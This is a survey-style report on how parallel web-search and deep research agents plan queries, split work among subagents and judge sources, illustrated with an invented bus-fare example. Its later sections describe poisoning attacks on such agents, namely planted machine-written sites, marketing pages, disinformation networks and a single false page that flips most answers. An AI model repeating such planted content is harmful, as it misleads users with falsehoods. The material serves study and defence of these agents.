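# Parallel web-search agents: how they go wrong and how to test them

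## What a parallel web-search agent does

A web-search agent is a language model that decides what to search for, reads the results and writes an answer with citations, often over many steps. Every model's training data stop at some date, called the knowledge cutoff, and searching lets the model find later information. If a bus fare changed in June 2026, the training data of a model with a cutoff early that year won't include the new fare, though the model can easily produce a plausible one. A deep research agent is a web-search agent that makes many searches and writes a long report with citations. Many of these systems now work in parallel by sending queries in batches, dividing a question among several agents, or answering the whole question several times.

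Parallel web-search agents descend from retrieval-augmented generation. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) fetched passages for a question from a frozen December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages, and wrote an answer from them. It could not look at the results and try another search. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave versions of the language model GPT-3 a live search engine and a text-only browser, with typed commands to search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage and stop. Google launched a product named Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI followed with its own in February 2025. Both spend minutes on a question before they return a cited report. In October 2026, OpenAI began letting some ChatGPT subscribers send one request to multiple agents at once (EconoTimes,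 *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users*, 2026). Ordinary search has moved in the same direction. Google's AI Mode splits a request into many related searches and writes one linked answer (Rijo, *Explaining AI Mode*, 2026). Google's chief executive said more than a billion people use it each month (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026), but it made up only 6.8% of the searches that the analytics firm Similarweb recorded in October (Goodwin, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, 2026).

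### One run, step by step

Suppose that in December 2026 a user asks which of eight invented cities raised bus fares that year, and by how much. The cities are Arlen, Brackwater, Corvane, Dunmere, Estwick, Farrowgate, Glenport and Hallin. Brackwater raised its single fare from $2.40 to $2.60, Corvane from $2.00 to $2.30 and Glenport from $1.75 to $2.00. Dunmere's council voted in November for a rise that starts in January 2027, so it does not belong in the answer. The other four cities did not change their fares.

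A run is one complete attempt at a question, from first query to final answer. The agent first decides whether to search. Many prompts, such as a request to shorten an email, don't need a search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. In the ChatGPT portion, about 6% of exchanges (42,273 of 690,754) involved a web search. The bus question needs one because some of the fares probably changed after the model's training cutoff.

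Next the agent turns the user's words into queries. Amani and colleagues found that the queries were much shorter than the prompts and grew more specific each round as the agents added dates, places and names, some taken from earlier results. An agent might begin with "Corvane bus fare increase 2026", learn from a result that the Corvane Transit Board sets the fares, and then search for the board's fare table.

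The search tool returns a list of titles, addresses and snippets (short extracts from each page), and the agent chooses which pages to open. In many systems the agent never sees the pages it opens. In *WideSeek-R1* (2026), a tool gives the agents a summary of the page, written to fit the query. In *W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026), one program downloads the page and a cheaper language model extracts what the agent asked for. That extra model can fail without any outward sign. In one *W&D* run, the download of a PDF about tuition at Virginia Tech came back empty, but the cheaper model made up a figure and the agent accepted it as fact. Some agents open no pages at all. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026), the search tool returns cleaned passages directly.

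Everything the agent reads takes up room in its context, the text a model can take into account at one time. Council minutes and fare tables from eight cities can fill much of it, so agents keep notes. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), treats this note-keeping (storing, revising and discarding findings) as one of four components of a deep research system, alongside planning queries, acquiring information and writing the answer. WebGPT began every action with a fresh context and carried over only a written summary. Notes lose detail. If the agent writes down "Dunmere: fare rise approved, November 2026" and leaves out the starting date, the final answer will probably be wrong, even if the council's page was clear.

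The agent then searches again or stops. Lin and colleagues write the whole run as a sequence:

⟨X, (R₁, A₁, O₁), (R₂, A₂, O₂), …, (R_T, Y)⟩

X is the question plus the agent's standing instructions. At each step the model produces some reasoning R and a tool call A, such as a query or a request to open a page, and the tool returns an observation O. At the last step, T, the model writes the answer Y instead of calling a tool. Each step depends on all the earlier ones, so a misreading at step 2 can still affect what the agent does at step 20. Developers usually cap the number of steps, and a low cap can reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 make one tool call per step on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. It answered 8 correctly without tools, 44 with a cap of ten steps, 66 with a cap of a hundred and 67 with a cap of three hundred.

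The agent finishes by writing an answer with citations. The rules for citing are often just part of the prompt. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reprints one set of instructions that require the agent to ground every nontrivial claim in what it retrieved and to cite only from the snippets that the search returned. Such instructions make good citations more likely but cannot enforce them, because the model writes a link the same way it writes the sentence before it. WebGPT was stricter and accepted a passage as a reference only if the program found the quoted words on the open page.

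In everyday use all of this is fairly brief. Averages from the donated conversations, for exchanges that involved a search, show how much material an agent sifts for each page it cites:

| Chatbot (data: Amani and colleagues) | Queries per prompt | Search results per prompt | Pages cited per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 43 | 4.0 |
| Claude | 1.8 | 17 | 3.5 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 41 | 0.7 |
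| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 14 | 4.9 |

A single deep research run, by contrast, often requires hundreds of searches, according to *DR Tulu 2* by Chen, Faria and colleagues. With runs that long, there is a strong reason to do some of the work in parallel.

### Three kinds of parallel work

**Fan-out queries.** One agent can send several queries in the same step. For the bus question, it might send eight, one per city, and get all eight lists back together. In the notation above, the single call A becomes a set of calls and the single observation O becomes a set of results, but the agent still has one line of reasoning and one context. This mainly saves time. Lin and colleagues compared one tool call per step with three on the same 100 BrowseComp questions. With single calls, GPT-5 reached 66% accuracy, took an average of 1,523 seconds per question and cost $102.50 for the set. With three calls per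 step, it reached 68% in 904 seconds per question, for $65.70. The accuracy difference of two questions is too small to rely on, but the savings in time and money are large.

Fan-out can also help with accuracy, because the agent can compare the results of overlapping requests. When the agent in the Virginia Tech case sent several extraction requests at once, the made-up figures disagreed, and the agent went looking for a better source. But more calls do not always improve accuracy. With a cap of a hundred steps, accuracy was 63% with eight calls per step and 66% with single calls. The agent also has to write every query in a batch before it sees any of the results. Shi and colleagues point out that this fails where one part of a question depends on the answer to another. For example, if the agent does not yet know the name of the regional authority that runs Hallin's buses, it cannot include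 that name in its first batch of queries.

In the donated conversations, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent search queries in batches, while Claude sent one at a time. When Amani and colleagues ran the companies' models through their APIs, only OpenAI's still sent batches. The researchers think the developers' instructions probably explain the difference.

**Subagents.** An orchestrator, the agent in charge of the question, can divide it and give each part to a subagent, which works in its own context and reports back. One subagent might take Arlen and Brackwater, another Corvane and Dunmere, and so on. Anthropic built its research product along these lines (Willison 2025, *Anthropic*). Using subagents also saves time, but its distinctive benefit is that each agent has less material in its context. The fare tables for Arlen never enter the context of the agent reading about Dunmere, and the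 orchestrator receives only short reports. In *Mosaic* (2026), the main agent can create up to three subagents at a time, up to ten times in a run. The subagents can search and open pages but cannot create other subagents. The main agent reviews their results, resolves conflicts and fills gaps.

The drawback of the extra room is that the orchestrator works from reports of pages it has not read. Subagents with separate contexts may also interpret the question differently. One that counts a fare rise from the day of the vote will list Dunmere, while one that counts from the day passengers start paying more would leave it out. The combined table will then be inconsistent even if each subagent follows its own rule perfectly.

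An agent can make **several full runs on the same question** instead of dividing it up. Four runs might each research all eight cities independently, and an aggregator would then turn their four answers into one. The aggregator can be a simple rule, such as a majority vote, or another model. The aim is to make the result more reliable, since one run may find a page that another missed, and agreement between runs may help show how far to trust the result. The best version of WebGPT, an early example, produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one ranked highest by a scoring model trained on human preferences. People preferred that answer to one from a single attempt 68% of the time.

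However, the gains level off. *Argus* (2026) argues persuasively that this happens because parallel runs tend to find the same evidence again, when the answer needs the evidence they all missed. If the top search result for Corvane is a newspaper article with a misprinted fare, and three runs have already relied on it, a fourth run that opens it adds another vote for the wrong fare.

Developers can stack these methods, and then the numbers multiply. Four runs with four subagents each, and three queries per step from every subagent, can put 48 queries in the air at the same moment. That is where latency and throughput come apart. Latency is the time one question takes; throughput is the number of questions a system finishes per unit of time. For a sense of latency, TWiT's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) timed a single question about heat-pump rebates in Sacramento. ChatGPT's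 ordinary web search took 2.5 minutes and four deep research modes took between 4 and 7. (ChatGPT's deep research mode also got the tax credit wrong where its ordinary search had it right, but one question proves very little.)

Parallel work can shorten the wait for one user while the system serves fewer users overall. Suppose a search provider allows 60 queries a minute and a run on the bus question needs 60. The system can then finish at most one question a minute, however many computers it has. If it makes four runs on every question, it can finish at most one every four minutes. Chen and colleagues describe the same bottleneck in training deep research agents, where limits on live search can mean that extra computing power no longer speeds anything up.

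### False, unsupported and unstable answers

An answer can fail in ways that require different tests. It is false if it does not match the facts. A claim in it is unsupported if the text of the cited page does not support it. An answer is unstable if it changes when the same system attempts the same question again. These faults often occur together, but each can occur alone.

In the misprint example, the newspaper gives Corvane's new fare as $2.20, and every run opens that article first and reports $2.20 with a link to it. The answer is consistent and its citation supports it, but it is false. Something similar happened in Lin and colleagues' experiments, on a question about the share of parliamentary seats that women held in Northern Africa in 2021. An agent queried a database of United Nations statistics, found 22.25% and reported that figure. The expected answer was 24.3%, the figure in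 the UN's own yearbook.

Suppose every run correctly says that Brackwater's fare went from $2.40 to $2.60, but cites the transit agency's home page, which doesn't mention fares. The claim is true but unsupported. A model can produce such a claim from facts it learned in training, or by guessing correctly. On a standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained it. Missing support is still a warning sign. Amani and colleagues had a model grade claims for factuality on a scale up to 5, and ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the adjacent citation supported them, compared with 2.84 when no retrieved page did.

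An agent can give different answers to the same question on different runs without any of them being false. When asked how much Glenport raised its fares, one run reports that a single ticket went up by 25 cents and another that a monthly pass went up by $6. Both figures may be true and both citations sound. More searching would not make the answers consistent, and the question needs to specify which fare.

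A test for one fault can pass an answer that has another. Repeating the run or checking the citation would not expose the Corvane misprint, because the article does give $2.20. Only a second source, such as the transit board's own fare table, would show the error. The Brackwater answer would pass a check against the true fares, even though its link is useless.

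## Deciding to search and writing the queries

An agent has to decide whether to search and what queries to write before it reads any pages. Mistakes here are easy to miss later, because an answer based on the wrong pages can still be fluent and carefully cited.

### When agents search

In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, chatbots searched more often over time. They searched often for questions about travel, weather and shopping, but rarely for programming and mathematics. People ask different chatbots different things, so these conversations can't show whether the models would treat the same prompt differently. To test that, the researchers sent 1,000 opening messages from the ChatGPT conversations to four models through the companies' APIs. Half of these messages had originally led to a search.

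The models differed widely in how often they searched. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Some of the difference may come from the developers' instructions. The researchers took the search rules from published copies of three OpenAI system prompts and gave each model the others' rules. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own rules and on 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's stricter ones. That is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat under the same rules, so the model itself seems to matter more than the instructions.

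To see whether searching helped, the researchers reran each prompt that had led to a search, this time with search switched off. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded the answers on a scale up to 5.

| Model (data: Amani and colleagues) | Prompts searched, of 1,000 | Factuality with search | Factuality on the same prompts, search off | Factuality on prompts it chose not to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
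| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

Each model chose which prompts to search, so we can't use the table to rank the models. Within each row, search raised factuality for three models and slightly lowered it for Claude. Claude's answers also became a little more complete (from 3.30 to 3.47) but less relevant (from 3.85 to 3.72). The last column suggests that models are fairly good at recognizing prompts they can handle from memory. But those prompts were probably easier, and the experiment did not test whether a search would have improved the answers.

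The grades are not very reliable. Three of the researchers checked 30 answers by hand, and the judge's factuality score fell within one point of their median only 67% of the time. One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale. The researchers' factuality scores were usually within a point of each other, but their weighted kappa was 0.005, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The gains of half a point or more are probably real. Claude's loss of 0.12 is too small to rely on, even though it is statistically significant, because the significance test assumes the judge's scores are accurate.

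Searching can do harm when a question has no proper answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concern the unknown future, rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential. Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable half, models rightly declined to answer or asked for clarification 47.7% of the time with search, down from 54.7% without it. This is probably because people write pages about what is known. When all the relevant documents a search returned indicated that the question was unanswerable, models declined at least 89% of the time, but such documents made up only 13% to 22% of what they retrieved.

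Some agents search too little, even when they have a search tool. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of one agent on 7,405 multi-part questions. The version with a three-billion-parameter model made 296 searches in total, while the seven-billion version made about 18,400. Both models are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about today's leading chatbots.

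### From a question to a few keywords

Nearly 80% of the prompts in the donated conversations had more than 20 words, while almost all of the agents' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. People usually type queries of two to four words. Pezzuti and colleagues' larger agent turned questions averaging 15.7 words into queries averaging about 8.5, but barely changed the length of questions that were already short. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to a research search service in the second half of 2025. Fact-seeking queries were the shortest, averaging 7.6 words, compared with 10.6 for how-to queries and 12.7 for analytical ones.

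Shortening a question into a search query is often harmless. The full question stays in the agent's context, so the agent can still check pages against any condition the query left out. The omission matters when the missing words would have changed which pages came back, because the agent can only check the pages it receives.

In the bus-fare example, suppose the user adds: "Leave out any rise that hasn't started yet." Suppose too that there are two towns called Glenport, and the user means the one in Marl County. A hasty set of queries could go wrong in several ways:

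| What the query loses | Hasty query | Likely results | Better queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date | Brackwater bus fare | The current fare, $2.60, with no earlier price to compare | Brackwater single bus fare 2025; Brackwater bus fare change 2026 |
| The negation | Dunmere bus fare increase 2026 | Reports of the council's vote in November | Dunmere new bus fare start date |
| The place | Glenport bus fare increase 2026 | A mixture of pages about both towns | Glenport Marl County single bus fare 2026 |
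| The open question | why Arlen raised bus fares 2026 | An older fare rise, or a rise on Arlen's trains | Arlen single bus fare 2025; Arlen single bus fare 2026 |

The hasty queries all look sensible and would all return pages about buses. The negation is the hardest part to put into a query. Adding "not approved" would probably bring up more pages about approvals, because search engines largely match words and topics. Searching for the fact that settles the condition, here the starting date, works better. Arlen needs two queries because newspapers rarely report that a fare stayed the same, so the agent has to compare two fare tables.

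There is some evidence that the date gets lost in practice. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on questions about statutes, including the law as it stood before an amendment. With web search, models did substantially better on recent questions than on older ones, which the paper attributes to search tools that favor fresh content and so return the current statute. The evidence is mixed, because the difference was not statistically significant without web search. But it suggests that even a query with the right year may need a date filter as well.

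Ambiguous names cause problems before the agent writes a query. Xie and colleagues asked models "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. On underspecified questions like this, models declined or asked for clarification 27.7% of the time without search and 22.0% with it. A page about either Tbilisi or Atlanta looks like a complete answer. An orchestrator can also lose information or add a wrong detail when it condenses a question into a task for a subagent.

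### Where later queries get their words

Among prompts that led to a search, the median number of queries was two for Claude and four for Grok. Claude sent its queries one at a time and went through more rounds than the chatbots that sent batches. Amani and colleagues found no clearly dominant strategy. They traced about 80% of the terms in first-round queries to the conversation history and about 30% to the latest prompt (the two overlap). Using the history helps when the user named the eight cities several messages ago, but it could also pull in an old topic, such as an earlier question about train fares.

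Narrowing the queries in later rounds helps only if the added detail is right. If the agent decides in its second round that Hallin's new fare began in March, every later query containing "March" may miss a change in September.

The studies differ on where the added words come from. Amani and colleagues found that earlier search results contributed a meaningful share for Grok but very little for ChatGPT and Claude, which kept drawing on the conversation. Ning and colleagues found that 54% of newly added terms had appeared in results the agent had already received, though the agent didn't necessarily take them from there. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) instead traced the key information in each query, using questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. For every model it examined, more than half of the queries started from something the model had come up with itself, and the share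 passed 60% in later rounds.

These findings can all be true, because a query can reuse several words from a retrieved page and still depend on a guessed name. BrowseComp questions also deliberately leave out names, which encourages guessing, whereas everyday prompts usually include them.

Guessing an answer first and then checking it is a quick way to search when the model's memory is good, but the agent can get stuck when it isn't. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the right answer from a test collection and let six models search what was left. They answered 6.2% of the questions correctly, whereas without search they had answered 26.1% correctly at least once in four tries. Some of that fall may come from agents declining to answer without evidence, which a user might prefer. But in the recorded runs, agents also reworded a failed query again and again when they should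 have tried a different idea. On a new set of 335 questions about obscure facts from the previous 90 days, agents with search scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, though human searchers needed similar effort for both.

A model can also give an outdated answer even when it has learned the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied cases where open models gave an old answer although the newer one could be recovered from them. Putting a date before the question brought out the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. The study didn't involve search, but the same error could spoil a query. For example, if a new authority took over Hallin's buses in 2025, an agent might still search for the old operator's name plus "fares 2026", find an abandoned website with an old fare table, and conclude that nothing has changed. Stating today's date in the agent's instructions is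 a simple precaution, though it won't help if the takeover came after the model's knowledge cutoff.

Training may encourage search agents to guess, because developers often reward correct final answers whatever the searches found. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found that a widely used copy of Wikipedia lacked documents needed for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. During training, the model still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once, presumably in large part from memory, and could be rewarded for doing so. Accuracy was 2 to 6 points higher when they trained the model on a collection that included the missing documents, a larger difference than between the training methods they were comparing.

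### What comes back

The results of even a good query depend on the search engine. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT's search returned an average of 14.1 results per query, Claude's 9.2, Grok's 9.0 and DeepSeek's 5.5. These results came disproportionately from a few sites, with the ten most common domains supplying 21.3% of ChatGPT's results and 32.3% of Grok's. In the test with identical prompts, those shares were 47.8% for GPT-5.3-chat and 29% for Grok-4.3.

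The chatbots also favor different sites. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok and ranked high on DeepSeek, but Amani and colleagues report that they were absent from Claude's. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping site, was prominent on DeepSeek and absent from the other three. If the only account of a fare change is a rider's post on Reddit, some agents could find it, but Claude probably could not, however well it worded the query. Claude would also avoid many unreliable posts. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found a similar pattern across 11,000 real queries and five search systems, where the same query could produce quite different sources. So differently worded queries are only one possible reason two chatbots disagree.

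Even after all this searching, roughly 15% to 20% of the claims in the answers had no support in any page the agent cited or retrieved. Amani and colleagues think these claims probably came from the models' memory. The model judges did better here, agreeing with the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time. But this check also covered only 30 examples, and the annotators agreed with each other just 78% of the time, so the 15% to 20% figure is a rough estimate.

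### Changing only the wording

Several experiments change a question's wording but keep its meaning. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from six standard datasets to make them informal, harder to read, ungrammatical or misspelled, or to phrase them as statements or commands. Twelve people also rewrote 600 of the questions in their own words. The researchers then gave the versions to systems that decide when to search Wikipedia.

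The human rewrites reversed the decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases. On one set of multi-part questions, accuracy fell from 63.4% with the original wording to 50.6% with misspellings. That test used a search tool that matches exact words, which misspellings disrupt. With a tool that matches by meaning, accuracy still fell, from 59.2% to 45.8% with misspellings and to 43.4% with the human rewrites.

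A small difference in a question's wording can grow as an agent searches. One question asked whether the director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years* or the director of *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* was older. A person rewrote it as a slightly garbled question about which director was born first. The first two queries were almost the same for both versions. By the fourth, the agent working from the rewrite was searching for "harvest 3000 years korean movie director", although the question didn't mention Korea, and it had stopped finding the pages it needed. Across the dataset, the more the queries differed from the original ones, the more the retrieved pages differed (a rank correlation of −0.75 between query similarity and page divergence). The link between missed pages and lost accuracy was much weaker, at −0.20.

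The two models in these accuracy tests are old and small, so current models probably cope better with typos. It is less clear whether they are also more consistent under ordinary rephrasing, since the larger of the two was more accurate but no more consistent.

Word choice can also skew the retrieved pages even when the query contains no mistake. *HistoRAG* (2026) searched a collection of texts from 1950 to 1979 with the vocabulary of different decades, taking the 50 closest passages each time. Passages from the 1950s made up 48% of the results with 1950s vocabulary, twice that decade's share of the collection, but none of the results with 1970s vocabulary. An agent that searches for a subject's history in today's terms could therefore miss its early years entirely, without any sign of the gap.

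Some questions assume part of their answer. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) gives the example "Which province in China did fortune cookies come from?", which assumes a Chinese origin, while "Where did fortune cookies originate?" does not. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small collections of documents about invented people and events to measure how such assumptions affect a search. They asked each question plainly, then again with a wrong guess attached: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

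The wrong guess cut accuracy by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34.0 for Qwen3-Next. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The two GPT models put the guessed name into their queries, and the search tool, which matches words, returned fewer documents that contradicted it. Qwen3-Next usually received the contradicting documents but opened them less often. GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly opened them but often still gave the wrong answer, losing 15 to 22 points. The documents were only about 17 words long and the search tool was very simple, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to the web, though the differences between models are more likely to.

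Slanted wording seems to have a milder effect on ordinary search engines. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that neutral queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo returned sources with somewhat higher factuality ratings than left-leaning queries did. The differences involving right-leaning queries were not statistically significant.

### Stopping too early

An agent might stop searching after it finds an article headed "Two cities raise bus fares this spring", which covers Brackwater and Corvane. If Glenport raised its fares in the fall, the answer will leave it out, and nothing in the cited article will look wrong.

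How much searching is enough depends on the question. In Lin and colleagues' test on BrowseComp, GPT-5 was still gaining accuracy well beyond ten steps. On the easier questions in Xie and colleagues' set, o4-mini's accuracy leveled off at about seven searches, while it kept getting worse at declining unanswerable questions as it searched more. In Ning and colleagues' study, over 90% of the sessions with more than one request had at most ten requests.

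A high cap doesn't guarantee a broad search, either. In Ning and colleagues' data, fact-seeking agents repeated near-identical queries more and more as a session went on. Xiao and Yu tested one possible cause by starting agents with a record of ten fruitless steps. Qwen3-Next then moved to a productive line of search only 23.5% of the time, compared with 87% after an equally long but neutral record and 100% with no record. The effect was weaker in seven other models, at 4 to 17 percentage points, and absent in MiniMax M2.5. Some agents may therefore benefit more from a fresh start than from a few extra steps.

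Training also affects when a model stops searching. Zhao and colleagues trained the same eight-billion-parameter model with four different reward schemes, and the resulting versions averaged between 1.67 and 3.00 searches per question. The version that searched most had 40% overlap among its searches, compared with 4% for the version with the least overlap. It was also the most accurate, at 66.1%, so some repetition may be worthwhile.

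For the bus question, a sensible rule is to stop only when each of the eight cities has a fare from before 2026 and a dated current fare, or a note that the agent could not find one.

### Remedies and their measured effects

**Rewriting the question** before searching can fix spelling and restore missing names. In Jang and colleagues' test, misspellings caused a 12.8-point loss, which is roughly the most that a perfect spelling corrector could have recovered. But rewriting is also risky, because the systems did worse on questions that people had rewritten while trying to preserve the meaning. A rewriter should probably copy names, dates and exclusions word for word and change only the rest.

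**Sending several differently worded queries** guards against a single bad choice of words. When *HistoRAG* combined the vocabularies of all three decades in one query, the results were spread far more evenly, with 28% from the 1950s, 38% from the 1960s and 33% from the 1970s. A breakdown by five-year periods still showed a skew, and whoever writes such a query has to know the old vocabulary in advance. The experiment measured only which passages were retrieved, so it doesn't show how much the answers would improve. For bus fares, the alternatives are easy to list ("fare", "ticket price", "tariff"), and an agent that can send queries in parallel can try them all in one step. Using several wordings may also make the output vary less between runs.

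**Searching for contrary evidence** can greatly improve accuracy or reduce it, depending on the model. Xiao and Yu added one line to the agents' instructions, telling them to search for evidence against their leading answer before finishing. In the trials with a wrong guess attached, this raised accuracy by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next, barely changed it for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lowered it by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5. MiniMax opened contrary documents more often with the added line, while GLM-5 opened them only slightly more often. The instruction evidently changes how some models use evidence as well as what they look for. Developers would need to test it on the model they use.

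**Making it acceptable not to answer** has more consistent effects. Xie and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt, and also tried adding documents to the search collection that said the questions were unanswerable. These are averages over six models with search:

| Remedy (data: Xie and colleagues) | Correct on answerable questions | Rightly declined on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
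| Tell the model that it may decline | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Show it examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Have it first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Add documents saying that the question is unanswerable | 70.9% | 53.8% |

The changes to the prompt raised scores by 10 to 13 points on unanswerable questions and lowered them by less than 2 points on answerable ones. They are worth making wherever a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. On the bus question, they would let the agent report that it found no 2025 fare for Hallin, when it might otherwise have guessed.

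## Judging whether retrieved pages can be trusted

The agent has to decide how far to trust each page it retrieves, because even a faithful summary will repeat the page's errors, as with Corvane's misprinted fare.

A page's position in the search results is little help in judging whether it can be trusted. Search tools rank pages mostly by how well they match the query, and a false article about Corvane's new fare can match as well as a true one, or better. For example, the transit board's fare table might be a PDF headed "Schedule C", while a careless blog post has the user's question as its title.

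### Stale, promotional and planted pages

The most common kind of bad source is an outdated page. Brackwater's transit agency might leave last year's fare table online, so one page on its site gives $2.40 and another $2.60. The agent then has to notice the conflict and work out which page is current. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines 256 real runs of Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, whose answers had all passed the service's own correctness check. In 32 of them (12.5%), the agent met conflicting pages and the answer didn't mention the conflict. The paper does not separate outdated pages from other causes of conflict, so this is only a rough guide to how often an outdated page goes unmentioned.

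Companies also write pages to get chatbots to cite them, which is called generative engine optimization. Sites where anyone can post are an obvious place for this. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) covered 176 questions in 11 topic areas. User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of the links that three open research agents retrieved, and 12.1% of the citations in commercial systems such as Gemini Deep Research. These figures include honest posts, so they measure how exposed the agents are but not how much marketing they retrieve or cite.

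Machine-written pages can be accurate, but machine writing also makes it easy to publish many versions of a false story. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment called SafeSearch, which placed one unreliable machine-written website among real search results in 300 test cases. These websites misled agents at rates of up to 90.5%, and false information that was hard to verify did the most damage.

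Some governments and their allies run networks of sites that plant false news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated stories from one network of fake local newspapers in a third of their responses (Sadeghi, 2024, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*). Its broader audits found that chatbots repeated false claims in the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later (NewsGuard, 2025, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*). In that time, developers had given the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions (Axios, 2025, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*). In January 2026 the figure was just over 28% (NewsGuard, 2026, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*). That audit tested 11 chatbots on only ten false claims, and the claims change with the news, so small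 changes between audits mean little. Results also vary with the language of the question. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, though it counted a refusal to answer as a failure.

Chatbots did better in a more recent test. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Bing's failed to debunk the story most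 of the time. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links. The first objection is a good reason not to treat these rates as error rates for everyday use.

Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. If he is right, a network of fake sites does the most harm on subjects that nobody else has written about. Publishing a correction doesn't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, got misinformation from several models both before and after it published its own fact-checks.

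### One false page among true ones

An audit on the live web can't show which page caused a chatbot's error. To test whether a single false page causes errors, researchers give an agent a task it can solve, add the page to the search collection and run the task again.

*DRNOISE* (2026) did this with 100 tasks. In one, the agent must find which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true page names the supplier, so the agent has to combine certificate dates with delivery records, and two separate sets of records lead to the right answer. The false page is a short trade review that names a different company.

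| Model (data: *DRNOISE*) | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Correct answers that switched to the planted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |

GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every task, but it often stopped searching before it had enough evidence, seemingly because of the false page. It averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it collected a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false page, it got 91 of 100 right, so it could usually weigh the evidence once it had enough.

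A simple formula in the paper shows how costly early stopping can be. Suppose an agent has seen the false page and needs *m* more steps to turn up a refutation, and that before each step it stops with probability *s*. Its chance of giving the false answer is

1 − (1 − s)^m

With a 10% chance of stopping at each step and five steps to go, that comes to 41%. A higher cap on searches would not help, because the agent stops on its own. The formula also assumes, too generously, that an agent always uses a refutation once it has one. In two of the three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer even after receiving text that refuted it.

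The test is deliberately hard because the model has to work out the true answer from records, while the planted page states a false one in a single sentence. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a page that stated the true answer outright, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100 (in follow-up tests with a single run per task), still well below its score with no false page. Fare tables state fares outright, so a planted page would probably do less damage on the bus question.

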